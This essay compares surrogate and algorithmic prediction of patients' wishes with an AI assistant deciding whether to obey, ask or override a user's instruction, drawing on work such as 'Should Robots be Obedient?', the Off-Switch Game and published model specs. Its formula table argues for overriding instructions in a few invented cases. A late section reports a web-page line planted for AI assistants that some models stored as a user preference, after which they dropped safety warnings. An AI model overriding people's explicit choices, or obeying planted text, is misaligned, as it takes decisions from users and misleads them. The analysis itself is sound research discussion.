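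These figures come from imagined situations because nobody can ask an unconscious patient what she wants. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they must absorb complicated medical facts while grieving. Surrogates' 68% accuracy is clearly better than chance, though Earp and colleagues' description of them as only slightly better than chance is fair for dementia.

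Talking about treatment beforehand seems to do little to help surrogates predict a patient's wishes. In the 2006 review, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were no more accurate than those who hadn't, and surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law. According to *I Wish I Knew*, these talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

Some surrogates may draw on their own wishes when predicting a patient's. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) reports that participants in a study of 153 people in relationships predicted that their partners' decisions would be much like their own. Surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia also seem to affect what they recommend for patients (*Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining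 Care for Older Patients*, Psychiatric News, 2026).

A coin toss is too easy a standard, because most people want the same thing in many of these situations. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could apply the rule, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

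The rule and the surrogates were equally accurate on average, but they may be wrong about different people. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that follows the majority is wrong about everyone else, but a husband who knows that his wife is in the minority can predict her wishes correctly.

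### From similar patients to the patient herself

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this approach into a proposal for a "patient preference predictor". As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would survey many people about imagined treatments and record their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences. A statistical model would then estimate what a particular patient would want. Rid and Wendler considered three levels of authority for the estimate. It could inform the discussion, settle the decision unless the surrogate objects, or settle the decision unless there are compelling reasons to think the estimate contradicts the patient's values.

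Group data can also carry the effects of past mistreatment. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A predictor trained on those records could mistake distrust of hospitals for a wish to be resuscitated.

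Earp and colleagues propose a personalized version, a language model with extra training on material about one patient. They suggest several kinds of input, alone or together:

- Her emails, posts and other writing, along with her health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors.
- Her answers to questions about imagined treatments.
- Her choices in experiments or games that make her trade one value against another.
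- What her relatives and friends say about her wishes.
- Population data, as a base for the personal material.

Developers could give health records more influence than shopping history by training the model on them more times. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how strong and certain these preferences are. For S, it might predict that she would want the feeding to continue even if most women like her would not.

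### Testing the predictions

If doctors stop the feeding and S dies, she can't tell them whether they were right, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her mind. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) recommend two imperfect tests. Researchers can ask competent people about imagined situations and compare their answers with predictions from relatives and from the model. They can also ask patients who are close to losing capacity what they want, then ask again if they recover.

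*Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a planned test with data from patients at Harborview, an American hospital. The researcher, Ahmad, can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it, and survivors may have wanted different things from those who died. He hopes the models will be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are in the imagined scenarios.

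As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed or formally tested a prototype of their proposal. The best published test used a simpler system. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used data likely to be in health records, and a third used richer information about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with the best reaching 70.6%.

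That result covers only one treatment and is based on what people said they would want, not on decisions made in a hospital. Like the surrogates' figures, it also needs to be compared with the accuracy of giving the most common answer for everyone. If two-thirds of participants wanted resuscitation, for example, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 67% of the time.

Language models have reached similar accuracy from small samples of answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten and then leveled off. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* used simulated patients. Three experts rated how well the model's recommendations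 reflected the patients' documented values, giving an average of 3.58 out of 5. These ratings don't show whether real patients would have chosen the same treatments.

The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype that learns from structured scenarios. This figure should be treated with caution because the university gives no sample size or comparison group, and people may agree with a recommendation because they have just read it.

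The other figure, 85%, comes from simulations of 1,052 people built from two-hour interviews. Earp and colleagues suggest that predictions based on similar interviews about medical care might also be 85% accurate, well above the accuracy of most surrogates. But the simulations' 85% was relative to how consistently people repeated their own survey answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a simulation with that score would match only 68% of them.

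### Prediction and respect

Acting on even a perfect prediction of a patient's wishes may not respect her in the way that following her decision does. Funer and Hempeler draw on Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued in 1990 that an advance directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs one makes a decision and authorizes others to carry it out. Predicting that she would have signed one does not give anyone that authority.

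A prediction doesn't carry the patient's authorization. That is a good reason to rank a directive above it, as Earp and colleagues accept, but a weaker reason to ignore a prediction when there is no directive, since a relative's guess lacks that authorization too. Funer and Hempeler see a use for predictors in such cases, but they want more investment in helping people write directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of similar efforts have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals.

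A model could also combine the two approaches by drafting a directive while the patient is well, for her to correct and sign. Her signature would give the draft the authority that a prediction alone lacks, provided she read it critically. Some patients might sign too readily. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study accepted a model's account of his views on national security even though it was based only on his silence.

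Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox have also criticized the personalized predictor. They argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding and applying her reasons, which a relative can learn by sharing her life. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't require relatives to understand a patient's reasons. If a grandfather has said he wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can follow his wish without knowing his reasons.

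Earp and colleagues add that a model can support its prediction with evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that the family could read such an email without a predictor, and that without similar evidence the prediction has little support. A predictor might still be useful when a patient left hundreds of weak hints and no clear statement. But the family would find such a prediction hardest to check, and weak hints can mislead, as when the model took a cheap kebab as evidence about wealth.

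People also leave most of these traces for other purposes. A cheerful post written for friends may be poor evidence of how its writer would want to die. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they plan their care, and that patients could exclude any source they distrust. But S never had the chance to choose, and Earp and colleagues take no position on whether doctors should use a predictor without anyone's consent. Sharadin adds that developers could reasonably build several predictors from different emails and posts, and that doctors would have no principled way to choose between them if the predictions conflicted.

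Some patients care more about who decides than about accuracy. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Following the predictor against the family's judgment would go against these patients' wishes even if it chose the right treatment. Earp and colleagues would let families decline to use the predictor unless the patient had asked for it, and they expect some relatives to welcome help with a distressing decision. Still, a wife who disagrees with the prediction may feel she has to prove it wrong.

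It is also unclear what the predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues want it to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen differently. They would give intravenous medication to an incapacitated patient who had refused it earlier only because of a morbid fear of needles. That seems humane, but the tests described above count a prediction as correct when it matches what people say they would choose. A model that correctly predicted the refusal would score well even though it recommended the wrong treatment. Someone has to decide whether a refusal expresses fear or values, much as Bernheim and Rangel's analyst has to decide which choices to discard.

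### Margo's earlier wishes and her present life

Illness can change what people want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. An unconscious patient has no present wishes to compare with her earlier ones, but a person with dementia may still show what she enjoys and dislikes.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this conflict in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She turned the pages of mystery novels without following the story, painted the same picture again and again, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin asks us to imagine that, years earlier, she had signed a document saying that if she developed Alzheimer's, she should not be treated for any other life-threatening illness. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would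 probably cure.

Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a painting session, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form views about her life as a whole, but he argues that her earlier views still count and that she had the right to decide how her life should end.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people don't think of their lives as a story that needs a fitting end. When Margo signed, she may have known little about what dementia would be like, and she can't reconsider now. Dresser also questions whether someone who has lost so much of her memory and personality should be bound by her earlier self. She would give Margo the antibiotics, because the person who would die without them is enjoying her life.

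Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argues that many people with dementia can still value things, and not merely want them, after they have lost the ability to plan their lives. When they can, others should help them live by their current values.

If Dresser's objections defeat a document that Margo wrote for this situation, they also defeat a prediction from her old emails. Dworkin's view gives predictions some support, because a model might identify her critical interests. But his argument from her right to decide applies only if she made a decision. The dispute matters in practice because, according to *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia* (Gilbert, 2026), people who want to avoid living with late-stage dementia don't qualify for the medical aid in dying that recently became legal in New York and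 Illinois.

### A patient who can answer

Suppose S regains capacity, understands her condition and refuses further artificial feeding, although a predictor gives a 90% chance that she would want it. Her doctors should stop the feeding, because her present choice takes priority over even an advance directive. The main argument for using the predictor is that it may be more accurate than her husband's guess, and that argument no longer applies now that she can decide for herself.

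The medical case therefore doesn't support buying Fund B after the saver has knowingly chosen Fund A. But if she were in a coma, Fund A were about to close, and she had left no instructions for that event, the medical case would support letting an assistant with authority over her account use her record to choose a replacement.

An assistant can't avoid this conclusion by treating her unexpected choice as a sign that she isn't competent. Doctors assess capacity by asking whether a patient can understand the relevant facts, apply them to her own situation, reason about the options and express a choice. Agreement with a prediction is not part of that test. If it were, a patient could never overrule a prediction, because each attempt would count as evidence that she was unfit to decide.

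## Obey, ask or override: rules for a conflict

Unlike a patient in a coma, the saver can answer questions. When her record suggests she prefers Fund B but she tells the assistant to pick Fund A, the assistant can obey her, ask her or override her. The best choice depends on how likely the inference is to be right and how much a mistake would cost her.

### What each option is worth

The calculation needs four quantities:

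- p is the chance that the inference is right, given that it conflicts with the instruction.
- G is what she gains if the assistant overrides her and the inference is right.
- L is what she loses if the assistant overrides her and the inference is wrong.
- c is the cost of asking her, including her time and any delay.

If obeying counts as zero, then

value of overriding = pG − (1 − p)L

value of asking = pG − c.

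The second line assumes that she answers correctly, so she gets the gain when the inference is right and avoids the loss when it is wrong. Overriding beats obeying only if pG exceeds (1 − p)L. Asking beats overriding if c is below (1 − p)L, and beats obeying if c is below pG.

Suppose the saver's λ is 1.5 if she cares about the climate in her investments at all. In that case, moving to Fund B is worth 0.9 percentage points of return to her and costs 0.6, so on $20,000 she gains the equivalent of $60 in the first year. If she gives the climate no weight in her investments, she loses $120. L is therefore twice G, and overriding is worthwhile only if p is above two-thirds.

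In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people's past choices were right about 56% of the time when they conflicted with an instruction. If p is 0.56, overriding the saver loses an expected $19.20, or 0.32G (0.56 × 60 − 0.44 × 120 = −19.20). Asking is worth $33.60 minus its cost, so it is clearly the best option if the question takes her a minute.

p should be the agent's accuracy when the person's record and her instruction conflict. The agent that saw people's choices in that experiment was right 74% of the time overall, but that figure includes the easy cases in which the record and the instruction agree. An assistant that used it would calculate a gain of $13.20 from overriding her. Even the 56% is only a placeholder here, because it comes from small gambles rather than savings.

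The table applies the formulas to the saver and to three other cases, with invented figures in dollars.

| What the assistant would do against the instruction | p | G | L | c | Value of overriding | Value of asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy Fund B after "Get me the highest return" | 0.56 | 60 | 120 | 2 | −19.20 | 31.60 | Ask |
| Buy Fund B after "Buy it anyway" | 0.03 | 60 | 120 | 2 | −114.60 | −0.20 | Obey |
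| Keep old photos that a user asked it to delete | 0.10 | 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 95.50 | 98.00 | Ask |
| Cancel a hotel room that a traveler asked it to keep | 0.80 | 300 | 80 | Can't ask | 224.00 | None | Override |
| Play soul to a man who asked for jazz | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | −0.19 | Override |

Once the saver has said "Buy it anyway," the inference is so unlikely to reflect her wishes better than her instruction does that even asking her again isn't worth her time.

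The photo case shows that a weak inference can justify a pause. The chance that the user would regret deleting the photos is only one in ten, but deletion is permanent, and keeping them for another day does almost no harm. In the traveler's case, free cancellation ends while she is on a long flight and the assistant can't reach her. She gave her instruction before her recent emails suggested that the trip was off.

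Overriding can also be the best choice when it is easy to reverse. If the saver would notice the wrong fund within a week and could switch for free, L would fall from $120 to about $2. Overriding would then be worth $32.72, slightly more than asking. But if there were only an even chance that she would notice, L would be about $61 and overriding worth only about $7.

### What the calculation leaves out

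Under the formula, the man who asked for jazz gets soul, for an expected gain of about one cent. Most people would find that presumptuous, because he said he wanted jazz. The formula includes only outcomes, so it gives no weight to a right to be obeyed.

We could add a cost R for setting an instruction aside, which applies even when the inference is right:

value of overriding = pG − (1 − p)L − R.

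If R is more than about a cent, the man gets his jazz. Someone who accepts Feinberg's comparison of a person to a sovereign nation would set R so high for informed choices about one's own affairs that no gain could outweigh it. R could be much smaller for the traveler, because her instruction may no longer express what she wants.

The assistant also has to estimate p, and it may be overconfident. In Yun and colleagues' study, the language model gave 95% confidence to a score that was three points too high. If the saver's assistant put p at 0.99, it would calculate that the risk of a wrong override costs her only $1.20 on average. That is less than the $2 cost of asking, so the assistant would skip the question that could reveal its mistake. A record of how she settled earlier conflicts would be a better source for p than the model's own confidence.

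Her answer may be wrong too, since a question's wording can influence it. If there were a 10% chance that her answer led to the wrong fund, asking would still be worth about $23. The drawbacks of asking also grow with the number of questions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warned that confirming trivial actions could train users to approve every request automatically.

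### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses proofs and simulations to compare a robot that always obeys with one that acts on what it infers. In each round, a person orders an action, usually a good one but sometimes a poor one. In the simulations, the robot has ten possible actions, each with ten features, and the person's goal is a set of weights on those features. The second robot estimates her weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores best, whether or not she ordered it. It can't ask questions.

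Consider a robot that learns what a person wants from her orders and can override them. If its model of her is correct, the best version of this robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if she ever makes mistakes. Any single order may be a mistake, but her orders together reveal what she wants. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when no other action would be better. A person who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from the robot, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less reliable evidence.

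If the robot's list of features leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose the saver's assistant considers only return and climate, and the bank adds Fund C, with an expected return of 6.2% and a climate score of 0.6. Fund B is better on both. If she asks for Fund C because it lets her withdraw money without notice, no positive weights on return and climate would make it a better choice than Fund B. The assistant would treat her order as a mistake every time, because its model leaves out withdrawal without notice.

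Irrelevant features do much less harm. A robot with too many features obeys more than it would with the right ones, and still does better than the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model. So the saver's assistant should allow for considerations such as easy withdrawal, her children and dislike of a bank, even without evidence that they matter to her.

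They also tested a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether an estimate of the person's values based on that order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. With a complete list of features, it nearly always would. Frequent failures therefore suggest that a feature is missing, and in that case the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

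The ordinary robot in that comparison used the weights that made the person's orders most likely. Unlike the theoretically best robot, it can choose its actions without knowing exactly how error-prone she is. It also obeys her first order whenever any other robot that infers her values would. Milli and colleagues suggest that this cautious approximation may therefore be safer than the theoretically best method.

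These simulated people have fixed goals and make random mistakes. The saver's goals may change, and her mistakes may follow a pattern, so the test could miss errors that matter for her. The simulations also measure only how well the outcome serves the person's goal, so they give no weight to a right to be obeyed. Even so, the conclusion is that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

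*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines the related question of whether a robot should let a person switch it off. Uncertainty about the person's goals gives the robot a reason to defer, though a weaker one if the person often makes mistakes. The same holds for the saver's assistant. If asking had no downside and she always answered correctly, asking would never be worse than obeying or overriding.

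### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and must use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

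According to passages from the new text quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI thinks that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not anticipate, but a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "risking paternalism or worse." OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made."

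A new subsection covers memories and earlier conversations. According to Mowshowitz's summary, models should use this context but not generalize too far from it or let it override the details of a request. The assistant can therefore mention the oil companies to the saver, but it has to buy Fund A if she still wants it.

The October 2025 version had more specific rules for agents. The user and the model had to share an understanding of which goals the model could pursue, how much it could spend and when it had to stop for approval. The model could not go beyond those limits even if doing so seemed in the user's best interest. It could assume that people have a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing, but this assumption could never override an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in philosophy, though OpenAI now lets users override the rule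 on controlling side effects.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to balance several aims: reading requests neither too literally nor too liberally, looking for the goals behind them, respecting people's right to make their own decisions, and caring about their long-term well-being. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Anthropic wants Claude to lean toward the person's autonomy. Claude may decline a request or suggest an alternative, but it should not do something different unless the person asks it to.

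Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can check whether a model has followed a rule more easily than whether it has used good judgment. Judgment may work better in cases nobody foresaw, but it relies more on the model's own view of what is good for the user. Neither approach allows an assistant to buy Fund B for the saver after she has knowingly chosen Fund A.

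A machine that declines an order usually restricts the person less than one that substitutes its own action. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) collects cases in which a machine might refuse an order, including a household robot that won't bring beer to its alcoholic owner. The article proposes a chain of command through which a user can override such an objection. Even without one, the owner could get the beer himself, unless the robot had poured it away.

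OpenAI's rules protect users better from a model's guesses about their values than from the companies that build products with the model. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Developers rank above users, so a broker could tell its assistant to discuss only the broker's own funds. The saver's instruction would still prevail over any inference about her values, but she might never hear of Fund A.

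Models also don't follow these rules perfectly. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2025 and earlier against their makers' published rules, using each company's own model as the judge. Anthropic's models complied in about 82% of tests, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Some of the failures were questionable. For example, the judges penalized models for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's rule called for only generic advice in emergencies. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a test suite that OpenAI has since built for its own rules.

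### Preferences that remove warnings

An assistant can override someone without refusing anything, by leaving out information they would need to choose differently. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with 100 everyday decisions and five AI models. It kept the questions and the facts about each user the same and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user's preferences or personality.

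In one case, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a gasoline generator to keep it out of the rain. Without any stored preference, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began by warning the user never to run the generator indoors or in the garage, because of carbon monoxide. With a stored note that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings, the model replied, "Under an eave or awning."

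The user had never asked for that. The model had saved the preference after summarizing a web page that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the planted line as the user's own preference every time. Afterward, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out at least one critical fact. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no such effect, so the problem is avoidable.

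A real preference also caused omissions. Without one, between 4% and 16% of answers missed a critical fact, depending on the model. With the note "Prefers short, simple answers," the range rose to 12% to 64%, and at least 78% of the answers that missed a critical fact didn't indicate that anything was missing. A person who asks for short answers has not agreed to lose a carbon monoxide warning. A short answer can also include such details, as Gemini once did when it gave the safe distance from the house in 23 words.

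Preferences that the models inferred themselves had a smaller and less certain effect. When a user mentioned feeling anxious and being hopeless with numbers during an unrelated chat, the models usually saved this as a general trait. Four of the five then left out critical facts more often, but some of that increase came from simply having had an earlier chat. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase, of 8 percentage points.

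Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's priorities, such as whether to take a train or fly with two young children. With no stored preference, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. When the request for short answers was in memory, Gemini picked without explaining 38% of the time and DeepSeek 33%. The planted line raised these rates to 80% and 95%. Users who asked for short answers therefore often had the decision made for them.

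Cahyono did not show that these omissions harm anyone. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan based on each answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition. But a capable model can use its own knowledge to fill gaps that a person with a new generator may not be able to fill. All five models were inexpensive, and no experts checked the list of critical facts.

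### Accurate inferences that people dislike

A more accurate inference isn't always more welcome. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave request and says she can still finish some work that night. The system infers that she may feel pressure to work while sick, and links this inference to the messages it came from.

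Participants were more curious than distressed on average, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some inferences misrepresented them, while others were correct but were ones participants wanted hidden or saw no reason for the system to have. Better inference would reduce discomfort about errors but could increase discomfort about correct inferences. Participants generally accepted the company behind the chatbot using the inferences, but were less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so.

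The participants were reacting to an inference they saw in a study, so their reactions may not predict how people would feel if an assistant spent money based on one. The reactions do suggest that permission to use an inference for one purpose isn't permission to use it for another. The saver might be happy for her assistant to suggest articles based on her reading about the climate, but not want her broker to know about that reading.

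### When people ask the assistant to decide

Obeying someone can also leave them with less control over their life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find those that could distort a person's beliefs, lead them to make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or result in actions that conflict with their values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or under 1,500 in the whole sample. The risks were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send its messages word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me."

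In those cases, Claude did what people asked. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so immediate approval is a poor test of whether an assistant has served someone well. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that many people may simply want to defer. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what a person values or does next.

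Their definition applies to both of the saver's funds. Buying Fund B against her instruction would replace her judgment with the assistant's. But if she asked for the highest return without realizing what it involved, buying Fund A could conflict with her values. Asking her avoids both problems, provided the question gives her the facts and leaves the decision to her.

### Showing and correcting the inference

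In a useful question, the assistant names both options and what the saver would give up with each, so that she can see what her instruction leads to. It could write: "Fund A has the highest expected return, 7.0%, and holds oil companies. Fund B holds none, but its expected return is 6.4%, about $120 less in the first year. Shall I buy Fund A?"

It is less clear whether the assistant should also tell her that it is mentioning oil because of her donations. The explanation would let her correct the inference, perhaps by saying she keeps her giving separate from her savings. But it could also sway her. An explanation based only on silence swayed one participant in Yun and colleagues' study. A reasonable compromise is to give the facts about the funds first, and to explain why it mentioned them only if she asks or after she has chosen.

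Cahyono tested two ways to stop a stored preference from removing important facts. In the test, the model's memory described an anxious user who preferred short answers, and the question also asked for a simple answer. The first method was an instruction never to leave out critical information and to say when an answer omits details. With it, the models disclosed almost all the omissions but still left out most of the missing content. The second method had the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, then write a short answer that included them. This restored more of the content in four of the five models. The share of DeepSeek's answers that missed a critical fact fell from 47% to 31% with the instruction and to 19% with the list. The saver's assistant could likewise list the facts about both funds before it consults her profile.

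People also need to be able to correct an inference at the point where it affects them. In Barua and colleagues' trial, people who had to open a settings page rarely changed their preferences, so a page of stored inferences will help few users. If the saver answers the question about the funds with "I keep my giving separate," the assistant should record that as a correction and give it more weight than years of donations. It should also record where each belief came from, as Cahyono recommends, so that it doesn't mistake a line on a web page for something she said.

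Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed, while others accepted a correct inference but wanted to limit who could use it. A delete button helps only the first group, because the second needs a way to keep an inference for some purposes and block it for others.

### Consent in advance and reversible defaults

Someone who expects to give in to temptation can ask an assistant to hold them to a goal. A smoker might say, "If I ask for cigarettes before June, wait a day before you order them." If he asks for a pack in May, the assistant has two instructions from the same man, and it can follow the earlier one without relying on an inference about his values. It has far stronger grounds for the delay than if it had guessed from his nicotine patches that he wants to quit.

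He may have good reasons to change his mind, so the agreement should delay his order, not block it permanently. Allcott and colleagues used a similar delay in their phone limits, which users could relax only from the next day. The agreement should also be specific and have an end date.

Ordinary rules for resolving conflicts can undo such an agreement. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction replaced an earlier one from the same person, so tonight's request for cigarettes could cancel the waiting period the user set earlier. An assistant that offers these agreements has to treat them as an exception to that rule and make sure, when the user sets one up, that they want it.

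When an assistant has to act before it gets an answer, it can choose the step that is easiest to undo. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead so that they can be recovered. Making the offer matters as much as choosing a reversible step, because it lets the user still insist on deletion.

Being able to undo a purchase protects the saver less when the assistant has overridden her. She can sell Fund B only if she notices that she owns it, and many people stay with whatever they are given. The assistant should therefore make her instruction the default and offer the inferred alternative as a change she can accept. If it buys Fund A and sends her a note about Fund B, she gets the fund she asked for even if she never reads the note.
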